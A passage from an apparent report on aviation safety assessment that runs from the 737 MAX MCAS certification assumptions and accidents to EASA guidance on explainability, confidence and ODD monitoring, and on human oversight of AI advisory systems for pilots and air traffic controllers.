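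Manufacturers don't normally do this calculation. EASA's guidance treats the probability of crew error as something engineers cannot usefully quantify, so an assessment either takes credit for the crew's response or doesn't. That makes it important to check each step.

### One sensor and a repeating command

The 737 MAX's larger engines tended to push its nose up at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wings and the oncoming air. Boeing added MCAS to counter this by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the adjustable surface at the tail. According to *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, published by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) in September 2019, MCAS operated when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up and the measured angle of attack passed a threshold.

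The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. If that sensor read too high, MCAS pushed the nose down. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with the trim switches on their control wheels. But if the reading stayed high, MCAS moved the stabiliser again five seconds after they released the switches. When the FAA (2021) reviewed the aircraft, it listed the single sensor and the repeated commands as its first two safety issues.

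Boeing first designed MCAS for tight turns at high speed and later extended it to low speeds near the stall. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international team chaired by former NTSB chairman Christopher Hart, examined the certification in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) and found no documented safety analysis of the software versions that followed the high-speed one. Boeing told the NTSB that pilots had reassessed the hazard in a simulator after the change and that the hazard's classification had stayed the same.

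Boeing classified an unintended MCAS activation as major in normal flight and as hazardous in a less usual part of the flight envelope (the range of speeds and manoeuvres the aircraft can fly). The hazardous classification limited its probability to 1 in 10 million. The safety analysis multiplied the probability of the failure by a 1 in 1,000 probability that the aircraft would be flying in those less usual conditions, so the failure itself could be as likely as 1 in 10,000. The Joint Authorities Technical Review team thought the FAA had intended the 1 in 1,000 figure for choosing flight tests, not for calculations like this.

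### What Boeing assumed and what it tested

Boeing assumed that pilots would notice an unintended movement because the trim wheel beside them would turn, the control column would become heavier or the flight path would change. They would correct it with the column and trim switches. If the movement continued, they would recognise a runaway stabiliser and follow a memorised procedure, which included disconnecting the electric trim with two cutout switches and then trimming by hand with the wheel.

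The safety assessment assumed that the pilot would take four seconds to respond, one to recognise the problem and three to react. MCAS moved the stabiliser by 0.27 degrees per second, so the stabiliser would move only about 1.1 degrees in that time. In the accidents, the first activation lasted nine or ten seconds, long enough to move the stabiliser about 2.5 degrees.

The four seconds came from FAA guidance that told test pilots how long to wait before responding to a fault. The Joint Authorities Technical Review team found no studies supporting these times for airline pilots. The three-second reaction time dated from decades earlier, when crews constantly watched their autopilots. Unlike test pilots, who know which fault is coming, airline pilots may be surprised and busy. The team cited a NASA study in which airline pilots took substantially longer, even when they expected the event. Yet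 manufacturers had to justify their assumed recognition time only if it was shorter than one second.

Boeing also concluded that several activations were no worse than one, because the crew would retrim the aircraft after each. Each activation would then start from the same position. But if MCAS moves the stabiliser 2.5 degrees each time and the pilot reverses only 1.5, the stabiliser is three degrees out of position after three activations, and the pilot has to pull much harder to keep the nose up.

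Boeing tested the pilots' response by moving the stabiliser in a simulator as MCAS would, without simulating the faulty sensor. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the column become heavier and saw the nose drop. They got none of the other warnings that a false angle-of-attack reading would produce on a real flight, such as the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and alerts that the two pilots' airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The test therefore gave little evidence about whether crews could pick out the stabiliser problem among several others.

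A separate Boeing analysis covered faulty angle-of-attack sensors, but only in the worst combination, with one sensor lost and the other giving false readings. Boeing had already classified that combination as catastrophic, so it did not update the analysis when it added MCAS. Nobody doing that analysis looked at what a single faulty sensor, a much more likely event, could do with MCAS installed.

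### Three flights with the same problem

For all three crews below, the stick shaker was active and the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed from around take-off. MCAS began moving the stabiliser after the crews retracted the flaps.

| Flight | What the crew did | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lion Air, 28 October 2018 | Corrected several movements before noticing that the aircraft was trimming itself. The captain used the cutout switches, turned the trim back on, then cut it out again when the problem returned. | The crew completed the flight, trimming by hand. |
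| Lion Air 610, 29 October 2018 | Corrected more than 20 movements in about six minutes, but the last few only partly. | The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. |
| Ethiopian Airlines 302, 10 March 2019 | Corrected the first movement only partly, countered the second and then used the cutout switches. Flight data suggest that they later turned the trim back on. | MCAS moved the stabiliser again and the aircraft crashed, killing all 157 people on board. |

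The NTSB concluded that none of the three crews responded as Boeing had assumed. This includes the crew that landed safely, who completed three checklists and did not recognise the problem at the first movement.

The Ethiopian crew correctly used the cutout switches, but the aircraft was still out of trim when they did. They then had to keep pulling on the column or turn the trim wheel by hand, and the wheel gets harder to turn as speed and the trim error increase. The Joint Authorities Technical Review team wanted the procedure to stress correcting the trim electrically before using the switches. The engineering simulator the team tried did not reproduce the forces on the wheel, so pilots could not have learned from it how hard the wheel was to turn.

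Three flights are too few to estimate how often crews would have coped, especially since two of them came to investigators' attention because they crashed. But they do show that a prompt, correct response was not guaranteed.

### Was it the crews or the design?

Indonesia's transport safety committee, KNKT, found several causes for the Lion Air accident, including the design of MCAS, which relied on one sensor and which Boeing had not disclosed to pilots (*Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia*, 2019). The sensor was a repaired part with a calibration error of 21 degrees (AVweb, *Lion Air*). The previous crew had not fully reported their problems, so the accident crew did not know that the aircraft had been trimming itself. Alerts, repeated MCAS activations and radio calls distracted them. KNKT also criticised pilot training (DW, *Indonesia blames 'design flaws'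 for Lion Air crash*, 2019).

The Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022) named only one probable cause, MCAS repeatedly pushing the nose down because of a false angle-of-attack reading. According to Fear of Landing's *Controversy Surrounds Final Report on Ethiopian flight 302*, the NTSB had argued that the crew's handling was also a cause. The final report left out the American comments, so the NTSB (2022) published them itself. Flightradar24 notes that the French investigators also published their own comments, an unusual step.

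The case for including crew performance is reasonable. The earlier Lion Air crew showed that pilots could control an aircraft with this fault. After the first crash, the FAA ordered a change to the flight manual that described the symptoms and told crews to leave the switches at cutout for the rest of the flight. The NTSB called the Ethiopian finding about missing MCAS documentation misleading, because Boeing had sent information to all 737 MAX operators four months before the second crash. In AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error*, John Lauber, a former NTSB member who later worked for Airbus, said investigators should have explored why the crew failed to take meaningful action.

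The argument about documentation is much weaker for the first crash. Boeing removed MCAS from the draft crew manual in early 2016, so the Lion Air pilots had to deal with a function they had never heard of. The Ethiopian pilots had more information, but they had to apply it close to the ground, with the stick shaker going and their instruments disagreeing.

The NTSB and the Ethiopian investigators also disagreed about why the sensor failed. The Ethiopian report blamed electrical problems dating from the aircraft's production, while the NTSB thought something, probably a bird, had knocked off the sensor's vane. The cause affects who was responsible, but it makes little difference to the case against the design. Birds hit aircraft, and one damaged vane should not be able to start a sequence that crews may fail to stop.

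An accident can result from both the design and the crew's response, so pointing to the crew's actions would not clear Boeing. Certification has to consider the pilots who will actually fly the aircraft. Boeing assumed that 737 MAX pilots would have experience on the previous 737, but some airlines had never operated one, and the Ethiopian first officer had gone straight to the MAX. If ordinary crews might reasonably respond late or incompletely, the manufacturer needs to account for that, even if a better crew would have saved the aircraft.

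### Why the usability rule did not help

EASA introduced a usability rule for flight deck equipment, CS 25.1302, in 2007, and the FAA adopted a similar rule in 2013. CS 25.1302 requires equipment to let trained crews do their tasks safely, whether they use each item alone or in combination with others. Equipment must behave predictably and let the crew intervene when appropriate. As far as practicable, it must also help them detect and recover from the kinds of error that designers can reasonably expect.

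MCAS would have been a good test of 25.1302, but Boeing did not identify it as a system that had to comply. The Joint Authorities Technical Review team found that nobody had assessed MCAS against the rule or designed human factors tests for it. The certification record suggested that the rule applied to the whole aircraft, but Boeing and the FAA had applied it only in part. FAA guidance did not make clear whether a manufacturer changing an older design could apply the rule only to the changed parts.

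The rule's wording may have contributed. The rule covers equipment intended for the crew's use, and MCAS worked in the background without its own control or display. An engineer could see it as part of how the aircraft handled and overlook that the crew would have to deal with a fault.

Even full compliance might not have corrected the safety assessment. A flight deck can be easy to use in general and still leave a crew unable to diagnose a particular fault in four seconds. To support the "major" classification, Boeing needed evidence of how pilots responded to that fault, with all its alerts, when they didn't know it was coming.

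### What changed afterwards

Boeing's redesign, which the FAA approved in November 2020, made the aircraft less dependent on the crew. MCAS now compares both sensors and stays off if they disagree too much. It acts only once for each high angle-of-attack event, and it can't move the stabiliser so far that the pilot can't control the aircraft with the column. Pilots also receive simulator training on the function. When EASA cleared the aircraft in January 2021, it let crews silence a stick shaker that had activated by mistake, to reduce distraction.

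The NTSB's 2019 report addressed the wider problem, the assessment process, in seven recommendations to the FAA. The board wanted manufacturers to consider every alert that could accompany a fault, and the FAA to develop proper methods for testing assumptions about pilots. It also called for systems that show crews which action matters most, drawing a parallel with Air France 447, whose crew received a series of failure messages that did not help them identify the blocked airspeed probes. AIN's *Test Assumptions Faulty During 737 Max Design, Says NTSB* (2019) reports that the board's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, spoke of a gap between the assumptions behind the certification and what happened in the accidents.

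In the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, passed in December 2020, Congress directed the FAA to require a safety assessment of each significant change to an existing airliner design. The assessment must cover effects on the whole aircraft and use realistic pilot response times. Manufacturers must also tell the FAA about any system that can change the flight path without a command from the crew. This disclosure requirement addresses the fragmented information that the FAA had received about MCAS.

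The Act also set a December 2022 deadline for new airliners to meet modern standards for crew alerts. Congress later exempted the remaining 737 MAX versions, but required the whole MAX fleet to get an additional, calculated source of angle-of-attack data and a way to silence false stall warnings. Operators have three years from the certification of the 737 MAX 10 to comply.

The FAA rewrote section 25.1309 in August 2024 to bring it closer to EASA's version, and the new rule took effect that September. It includes the ban on single failures that cause catastrophes, which was previously in the FAA's guidance on fail-safe design. An advisory committee had recommended much of this more than 20 years earlier. The rule doesn't set a pilot response time, so a manufacturer still has to propose one and persuade the FAA that it is realistic.

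### When a person is the safeguard against AI errors

Developers of AI for aviation often say that the pilot or controller makes the final decision. A safety assessment that relies on this assumes that the user will catch the AI's errors. That assumption needs the same kind of evidence as an assumed pilot response to a stabiliser fault.

Faults may be harder to notice with AI, because a wrong recommendation can look exactly like a right one, whereas an MCAS fault moved the trim wheel and made the control column heavy. A controller who suspects an error may not know whether the AI has bad data, has left its operational design domain or has found a solution that the controller missed. There may be no checklist for any of these. If the controller has to work out an alternative from scratch, the time left may depend on how long the AI's advice had seemed acceptable.

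Suppose an AI component makes a hazardous error once in 1,000 flight hours. For the risk to fall to once in 10 million hours, its users could miss no more than one error in 10,000. They may miss far more, particularly if they rely on the same faulty data as the AI or find the same situations difficult. A test in which users catch obvious errors would therefore provide little evidence that they would catch the errors that matter most.

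The developer should specify which errors the user is expected to catch, what will reveal them, what the user should do and how long this can take. Testing should include users who are doing their normal work and don't know when an error is coming. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (Zietsman, 2026) makes a similar point about written rules for AI systems. An instruction to review outputs before accepting them is inadequate unless it explains what to check and what to do if an output fails.

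European guidance is still developing. Issue 02 of EASA's Concept Paper lists people's limited ability to understand machine learning among the challenges EASA has to address, and has separate sections on managing errors and failures. According to Zietsman, the standards body EUROCAE was aiming to finish ED-324, its standard for AI in aviation, in December 2026.

If the developer can't show that users will catch enough errors, it can make the AI more reliable, add an independent check or limit the harm a wrong output can do. Telling users to be more vigilant won't fix the assessment. Boeing eventually made similar design changes to MCAS when it added the second sensor and limited how far the function could move the stabiliser.

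## What an explanation has to tell a pilot or controller

To help users catch an AI's errors, developers often propose that the system explain its advice. EASA calls this operational explainability, meaning the ability to give end users understandable, relevant and timely information on how an AI-based system reached its result. Such information can prevent surprises only if surprises come from gaps in users' expectations, information can close those gaps, and users can absorb it in time.

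### From surprise to explanation

A surprise always involves a gap between what the user expected and what the automation did. An explanation can help only if that gap comes from something the user did not know, which isn't always the case. The Dutch pilot whose aircraft turned back towards the start of its approach knew the reason and was still surprised. The 737 MAX crews reasonably expected that their aircraft would not keep pushing its nose down. An explanation might have helped them identify the fault, but they mainly needed MCAS to stop.

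Even when the problem is missing knowledge, an explanation helps only if someone can supply the right piece. On the MD-88, one sentence saying that turning the wheel during the capture cancels the level-off would have been enough. A neural network may have no reason that short. Its developer can always offer a simplified one, but if it is false, the user gets a new wrong expectation. A true explanation can also leave out what the user needs. Knowing why a system turned an aircraft left this time does not let a controller predict whether it will do the same next time. Extra information can also make the important part harder to find, as the string of failure messages did for the crew of Air France 447.

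Time is often the tightest limit on an explanation. The MD-88 needed about 15 seconds to climb its last 1,000 feet. People read roughly four words a second, so a 40-word explanation would have taken ten of those seconds to read, even if a pilot had started at once and had nothing else to do. Spoken explanations compete with the radio. But instructors can teach much of the information months in advance.

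The argument therefore holds best when a short, true statement can correct the user's expectation while there is still time to act. This is usually possible when choosing a diversion airport, but not when there are only 20 seconds to avoid a collision.

### Alternatives to explaining

Designers can also prevent surprises, or limit their effects, without explaining anything. The MD-88's missed level-off shows how the options compare.

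| Remedy | What it could look like on the MD-88 | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Explanation | A message that turning the wheel has cancelled the level-off | The pilot has to read it and act within seconds |
| Simpler behaviour | The altitude stays armed until the autopilot is holding it | The change can have side effects elsewhere |
| Preview | A line on a display that shows the aircraft climbing past 5,000 feet | The pilot has to look, and the prediction has to be right |
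| Better control | One button that levels the aircraft at once | It helps only after the pilot has noticed the problem |

Simpler behaviour is usually the best choice where it is available, because it works even when nobody is looking at the display. Boeing simplified MCAS by limiting it to one activation per event. A simpler system may be less capable, though. An assistant that always recommends the nearest suitable airport is easy to predict, but it would recommend that airport even if a storm were approaching it.

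A preview is useful when automation is about to act, and better control limits the damage if a surprise still happens. For example, an assistant could draw a new route on the map, load it into the flight management system only after the crew accept it, and let them restore the old route with one button.

These alternatives are less helpful when a crew has to judge whether advice is good. A preview of the route to a diversion airport shows where the aircraft would go, but the crew also need to know why this airport is better than the one they had in mind. Explanations are most useful for that kind of decision.

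### Explanations for engineers and investigators

EASA deals separately with explanations for engineers, certification authorities and safety investigators, in objectives EXP-01 to EXP-09 of Concept Paper Issue 02. Engineers use these explanations to strengthen the link between inputs and outputs, find remaining bias and check for unintended behaviour. They may study a whole image-recognition network, for instance by finding the pictures that most strongly activate part of it, or a single output, for instance by highlighting the parts of a picture that affected it most.

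Vatn and Myklebust (2026) argue in *Human factors in the age of AI* that an organisation needs people and processes, as well as software tools, to explain an AI system to everyone who has to understand it. For example, an air traffic control provider might need a specialist who can turn a developer's findings into a briefing for controllers.

EASA wants developers to provide the means of recording data for three purposes. The airline or air traffic provider uses the data to check that the system is safe in daily operation. The developer uses it to check whether real inputs are drifting away from the operational design domain (ODD). After an accident, investigators use it to reconstruct the sequence of inputs and outputs and to look for moments when communication between the system and its user broke down. This may require voice recordings or images of the user's workstation. For an airborne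 system, the memory has to survive a crash.

These records show what a network received and what it produced, but not why. If the developer has kept the exact version of the network, engineers can rerun it with slightly different inputs to see which changes affect the output. That may take days, whereas a pilot needs an answer in seconds.

### EASA's attributes and objectives

EASA proposes that developers judge explanations for end users by five attributes: understandability, relevance, level of abstraction, timeliness and validity. Objectives EXP-10 to EXP-19 turn these into tasks for the applicant, the company seeking approval for the system. EASA sees a need for specific explanations from Level 1B upwards, except at Level 3B, which has no end user. It considers existing interface rules sufficient for Level 1A.

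| Objective | What the applicant should do | Subject |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EXP-10 | Work out what explanation users need for each output that matters to their task | Need |
| EXP-11 | Present explanations clearly and unambiguously | Understandability |
| EXP-12 | Define explanations that let users judge whether a decision or action is appropriate | Relevance |
| EXP-13 | Match the amount of detail to the task, the situation, and the user's expertise and trust | Level of abstraction |
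| EXP-14 | Let users adjust the detail, if the system can be customised | Level of abstraction |
| EXP-15 | Define when explanations will be available | Timeliness |
| EXP-16 | Let users request an explanation or more detail | Timeliness |
| EXP-17 | Ensure that explanations are valid | Validity |
| EXP-18 | Include procedures for ODD and confidence warnings in training and instructions | Monitoring |
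| EXP-19 | Inform users of unsafe operating conditions in time for them to act | Monitoring |

To work out what users need, a developer can start from their questions. *A User-Centered Ontology for Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (Bernard, Perello-March and colleagues, 2024) proposes a structured vocabulary for writing explanation requirements, which expresses a user's need for an explanation as a question. A pilot is more likely to ask "Why not the nearer airport?" than how a network weighs its inputs.

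EASA suggests six kinds of content that could make an explanation relevant: the system's goal, the background to its training, its usual way of reasoning, the features of the situation it analysed, the trade-offs it made and the sources of its data. Sources matter in a two-pilot cockpit because pilots who rely on different weather reports may reach different conclusions about the same advice. A display with all six would take too long to read, so designers have to choose which to include.

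The level of abstraction is the amount of detail in an explanation. EASA expects novices to need more detail than experienced users, and everyone to need less when time is short. It adds that a user who trusts the system may accept less detail. But users who trust a system too much are the most likely to miss its errors, so designers should keep any detail that could reveal a wrong output, such as the age of a weather report, even for users who rarely ask for more.

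EASA would let the designer fix an explanation's level of detail, let the user set it in advance, or let the system adapt it to the situation. Automatic adaptation adds a risk because a display that changes its own content has modes. A pilot who sees no weather warning would need to know whether the weather is good or the system has switched to shorter explanations.

EASA gives the least guidance on validity. EXP-17 is one sentence long, and EASA suggests no method of meeting it. Yet a false explanation is more misleading when it is clear, brief and well timed. One possible test is to change the factor the explanation names. Suppose an assistant rejects an airport and gives an approaching storm as the reason. If it still rejects the airport after testers remove the storm from the data, the explanation was false or left out another reason. Such tests matter especially when a language model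 writes the explanation and separate software makes the choice, because the model can produce a convincing reason that played no part in the choice.

EASA does not assume that every explanation should increase trust. If a system reports its own malfunction, for example, the user ought to trust it less.

### Before, during and after an action

EASA uses the term latent explainability for knowledge gained in training that lets end users interpret a system's behaviour themselves. For example, a pilot who has learned that a diversion assistant ignores passengers' onward connections can work out why it didn't suggest the airline's main base, without having to read an explanation in flight. But this works only for behaviour that developers can describe, and only until an update changes that behaviour.

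EASA wants users to receive information during operation before a decision or action that will affect the flight. In its example, the crew should know before a system lowers the undercarriage, because the lowered wheels change the aircraft's performance. Advance notice also gives the crew time to respond and avoids startling them. EASA recommends giving information about short-term, tactical steps beforehand, while information about long-term strategy can come as the system decides or acts.

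An explanation after the event can update the user's picture of the situation or answer a question the user had no time to ask. EASA holds that in a time-critical situation, the end user neither needs nor benefits from a real-time explanation. TCAS supports this view, because a crew that receives a "climb" advisory has only seconds to respond, and reading a reason would delay them. They need a rule, learned beforehand, about which instruction takes priority, and the Tupolev's crew over Überlingen had no clear one.

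A user who has no time for an explanation probably has no time to check the advice either. If a developer leaves out an explanation for this reason, the safety assessment should not assume that the user will catch the system's mistakes.

### Confidence indications and ODD alerts

Users also need to know when advice may be unreliable. The European Cockpit Association told Halldale that an AI-based system at the limits of its operational design domain (ODD) may stop giving answers, or may suggest made-up solutions without indicating that they are made up. Made-up solutions are harder for a pilot to notice than missing answers because they can look like any other advice.

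EASA therefore asks applicants to have the system monitor whether its inputs are within the ODD, whether its outputs are within their performance limits and whether its confidence in an output is high enough.

A confidence indication helps only if users know what it refers to. A crew can use a 90% chance of landing at an airport with the required fuel, but "90% confidence" in the airport is too vague. The figure also has to be calibrated, so that results given a 90% chance happen about 90% of the time. Developers have to test this on realistic data, because neural networks can assign high confidence to wrong answers, particularly in conditions unlike those in their training.

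An ODD monitor partly addresses this weakness by checking the inputs instead of the answer. EASA wants it to consider both their range and distribution. A range check alone would flag an aircraft that climbs too fast for VerticalCAS. Distribution is harder to check because a strong crosswind and an icy runway might each be within limits even though the training data rarely included them together.

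Users need a procedure for each kind of warning, because neither proves that the advice is wrong. When confidence is low, a crew might compare the advice with another source and reject it if the two disagree. After an ODD alert, it would usually be safer to stop using the output and return to the ordinary procedure. The instructions should also cover an alert that arrives after the crew have accepted the advice, when the aircraft may already be flying to the wrong airport.

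Training should also prepare users for false alarms. Suppose an assistant gives advice 1,000 times and is outside its ODD ten of those times. If the monitor catches nine of these but also alerts on 5% of the other 990, crews will see about 59 alerts, of which only nine are real. They might soon start to ignore the alerts. Simulator practice can show crews why a mostly false alert still matters, but reducing the number of false alarms would probably help more.

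### Two ways to design the display

EASA's objectives leave open what a designer should put on the screen. Two methods from human factors research give more direction.

The situation awareness-based transparency model describes what a display should show about a system at three levels. Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory introduced it in 2014, adapting Endsley's three levels of situation awareness. The first level covers the system's goals, status and plans. The second adds its reasoning, including the constraints it took into account. The third adds its predictions and their uncertainty. A tool that resolves conflicts between aircraft might show a proposed ten-degree right turn at the first level, the conflict and the reason for rejecting a climb at the second, and a predicted separation of seven miles, give or take one, at the third.

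The model is a useful checklist for finding missing information. But showing all three levels for every recommendation could overload a busy controller. The second level is also only as accurate as the system's account of its own reasoning.

Ecological interface design starts from the task instead. Kim Vicente and Jens Rasmussen developed it around 1990 for complex systems such as industrial plants. Designers analyse what physical laws, operating rules and equipment limits allow, then display these constraints so that users can see which actions would work. Researchers at Delft University of Technology have applied the idea to air traffic control, using a diagram that marks the combinations of heading and speed at which an aircraft would come too close to others. A controller can see whether a proposed heading is safe and which other headings are safe.

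With such a display, the controller can check advice without relying on the system's account of its reasoning. This is valuable if a neural network cannot give a valid account. The display is also useful when the system offers no advice. However, it shows only the constraints its designers knew about and could measure, and faulty data will distort it. It may also show ten safe headings without revealing why the system chose one of them. A designer could combine the methods, using an ecological display to show the constraints and a short statement to explain the choice.

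### An assistant that proposes a diversion airport

EASA lists a diversion assistant as an example of Level 1B. In this example, an airliner has 4,600 kg of fuel left when its destination closes. The crew plan to land with at least the final reserve of 1,200 kg, enough for 30 minutes of holding (flying a waiting pattern). The airline wants another 1,000 kg to allow for delays. The airports and figures are invented.

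| | Alder | Birch | Cedar |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flying time | 22 minutes | 38 minutes | 55 minutes |
| Fuel used on the way | 1,000 kg | 1,700 kg | 2,500 kg |
| Fuel above final reserve on landing | 2,400 kg | 1,700 kg | 900 kg |
| Weather | Thunderstorm expected in 25 minutes | Clear, but the report is 40 minutes old | Clear |

The assistant recommends Birch. Alder is nearer, but the storm should arrive there only three minutes after the aircraft, so a short delay could prevent a landing. Diverting to Cedar would leave the aircraft 100 kg below the airline's fuel margin. Diverting to Birch now would leave it 700 kg above the margin. Holding uses 40 kg a minute, so the crew can hold for about 17 minutes while they decide before Birch would also put them below the margin.

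| Stage | Information |
| --- | --- |
| Taught beforehand | What data the assistant uses, what it ignores (such as passengers' connections and maintenance), the limits of its ODD, what its confidence figure means, and practice in rejecting bad advice |
| Shown at once | Birch, 38 minutes, 1,700 kg above reserve. Alder: storm due 3 minutes after arrival. Cedar: below fuel margin. Birch weather 40 minutes old. Decide within 17 minutes. |
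| Given on request | The full comparison, the source of each weather report, the effect of changing an assumption, and the same figures for any airport the crew enter |
| Recorded | All inputs, the software version, how each option scored, what the display showed, any confidence or ODD warnings, and what the crew requested and decided |

The crew can read the immediate message in about seven seconds. It explains why they shouldn't go to Alder, which is the question they are most likely to have. It also shows them the weakest evidence, the old weather report, which they can check by radio. An ecological display could add a map of the area the aircraft can reach with its fuel margin intact. Cedar would lie just outside this area, and the crew would see the area shrink as they held.

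Now suppose the aircraft is also leaking 50 kg of fuel a minute, and the assistant predicts fuel use from the engines' normal consumption. The leak would take another 1,900 kg on the way to Birch, so the aircraft would land there with 1,000 kg, less than its final reserve. It would reach Alder with 2,500 kg. At first, the assistant would still recommend Birch, perhaps with high confidence. Its explanation would be valid, because it would accurately describe how the assistant reached its result, but the result would be wrong.

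The assistant's ODD should therefore exclude fuel leaks, and its monitor should compare the fuel leaving the tanks with the fuel reaching the engines. If the two differ too much, the display should withdraw the recommendation and show fuel loss as the reason. The procedure would then direct the crew to follow the fuel leak checklist and choose an airport without the assistant. They might well accept the risk of the storm and go to Alder. They would need to practise this, because crews can also make the opposite mistake, as the first officer did when he or she wrongly diagnosed a leak from a fuel imbalance warning.

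### What the European rules require

Issue 02 is guidance, so EXP-10 to EXP-19 are not general legal requirements, although EASA can refer to them in an individual certification project. NPA 2025-07, a regulatory proposal from November 2025, is a step closer to law, and EASA describes it as detailed specifications that respond to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. EASA told Halldale that operational explainability and human-centred design are key to ensuring operators understand a system's limitations and can intervene safely. The proposal would also limit, at least initially, how safety-critical an AI system may be.

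In September 2026, EASA still presented these specifications as a proposal. It also told civil aviation authorities that putting a person "in the loop" is not enough, and suggested they ask applicants whether the role they expect that person to have is realistic in abnormal operations. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation* gives 2026 as the planned date for the second proposal. EASA's terms of reference for the work list Regulation 2017/373, the source of the functional system definition, among the rules affected.

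Issue 03 of the Concept Paper is also unfinished, and EASA's document library still lists it as proposed. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, the draft separates operational from technical explainability, and its Level 3 includes remote oversight, in which a person intervenes only after an alert. That person may know nothing about the flight when the alert arrives, so an explanation would need to cover the state of the flight as well as the system's reasons.

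Articles 13 and 14 of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) are less specific to aviation. *Article 13*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret their output and use it appropriately. The instructions for use must cover the system's accuracy, its foreseeable risks and, where applicable, its ability to provide information that explains its output. The deployer is usually an organisation, such as an airline, so a thorough manual could meet much of Article 13 even if pilots received little explanation in flight.

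Article 14 requires a system's design to enable the people overseeing it to understand what it can and cannot do, notice unexpected behaviour, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard, override or stop it. The article doesn't specify how quickly they need information. EASA's timeliness objectives deal more directly with a controller who needs five minutes to understand a recommendation but has only 30 seconds.

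The requirements for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. In July, the European Union postponed them because standards and national authorities were not ready. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I.

Aviation is regulated separately. The European Commission must take the high-risk requirements into account when it adopts aviation rules on AI safety components, without interfering with existing certification and oversight. As *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains, the July amendment added this duty to seven more articles of the EU's main civil aviation law. For the maker of a diversion assistant, the details of any duty to explain its recommendations will therefore depend on the aviation rules that EASA is still preparing.

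## Experiments on whether explanations help

EASA's objectives are based on the idea that a good explanation helps pilots and controllers judge an AI-based system's advice. Experiments only partly support this idea. They also measure different outcomes, and a display can improve one outcome while making another worse.

| Outcome | Question | Usual measure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Understanding | Can users work out what the system is doing and why? | Ratings, comments or test questions |
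| Workload | How much effort does the work take? | Ratings, heart and eye measurements, performance on other tasks |
| Trust | How willing are users to depend on the system? | Questionnaires |
| Acceptance | Do users follow its advice? | How often, or how closely, they follow it |
| Error detection | Do users reject its advice when it is wrong? | Decisions about wrong advice that researchers have planted |

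The last row is the only one that deals directly with the role safety assessments often give the user, and the one aviation studies measure least.

### Controllers watch Hawk and Falcon

In Project Bluebird, the UK air traffic control provider NATS, the University of Exeter and the Alan Turing Institute are developing software agents that propose clearances. *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Procter, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) reports preliminary findings from the project. Controllers watched two agents run a simulated sector and said aloud what they thought of them.

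Hawk follows rules and decides on one clearance at a time. Falcon looks for the most efficient plan for an aircraft entering the sector, finds the other aircraft that affect this plan, then the aircraft that affect those, and plans for all of them together. An aircraft can therefore influence the plan without coming near the entering aircraft.

The researchers asked controllers beforehand what would help them follow an agent's decisions. They settled on highlighting the "relevant aircraft", meaning the traffic that limits what the agent can safely do with a selected aircraft. The display also showed planned routes for Falcon and a running list of recent clearances for both agents.

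The highlighting helped controllers find out why Hawk was too cautious. Hawk had marked one aircraft as relevant because a faster one was behind it, but the difference was only 12 knots, which one controller called "basically nothing". At that rate, two aircraft ten miles apart would take 25 minutes to reach the five-mile limit.

The display helped less in another case. Hawk kept giving headings to an aircraft that the controllers would have returned to its own navigation. They noticed this odd behaviour from the traffic itself, and the aircraft highlighted on the display did not help them understand it.

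Controllers generally found Hawk easier to interpret than Falcon. They valued seeing Falcon's complete plans, but one described them as "a lot to interpret". Falcon showed more of its plans than Hawk did, but this may not be why it was harder to interpret, because the two agents differ in many other ways.

Trust depended on whether the agents controlled traffic well. Controllers often judged that the agents did not, and one reported becoming more negative each time an agent failed to plan early for a pair of aircraft. The displays gave controllers better reasons to trust or distrust an agent, which is more useful than raising trust in every agent.

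This evidence is encouraging about understanding but weak about catching errors in live work. Procter and colleagues do not report how many controllers took part, and they did not test a version without the displays for comparison. The controllers watched the agents without handling any traffic of their own, and the researchers had asked them to comment on the agents' behaviour. Most of the controllers' criticisms concerned inefficient or inelegant control. An agent that missed a conflict would be more dangerous, and the clue on the display would then be the lack of a highlight on an aircraft. People may find it harder to notice a missing highlight than an unnecessary one.

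### How controllers come to trust a tool

A companion study, *Trust & Air Traffic Control* (2026), looked at the trust controllers already have in their colleagues and equipment. Procter and Rouncefield observed work in two UK operations rooms and interviewed controllers, but did not test any agent.

They found that controllers adjust their trust to the person and the situation. Controllers use more shortcuts and unspoken agreements about handing over aircraft when they work with an experienced colleague whose style they know. They spell out their intentions and work more formally with a newly qualified colleague, but still trust that colleague to a degree because they trust the training and checks the colleague has passed.

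Controllers similarly learn from experience and from each other when a conflict detection tool needs checking, and they compare it with other tools when in doubt. They are trained never to rely on a tool alone when making a decision.

If trust works like this, a single rating from one to five can't capture most of it. A controller might trust a tool fully with two aircraft in level flight and hardly at all when one is climbing, and this would be better than moderate trust everywhere. Trust also takes time to develop, as the LOKI project at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) concluded. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DLR studies human-AI collaboration for future flight operations*, the project also concluded that clear explanations, training and step-by-step introduction all contribute.

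Checking a tool also requires skills that using it might erode, and a better explanation would not replace the practice that maintains them. UK controllers must spend at least 14 hours a month controlling traffic to stay qualified for a sector. Procter and Rouncefield warn that a controller who only supervises an agent may lose some of the skills needed to judge it. They suggest rotating roles and continuing hands-on work.

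### An explanation that no controller has tried

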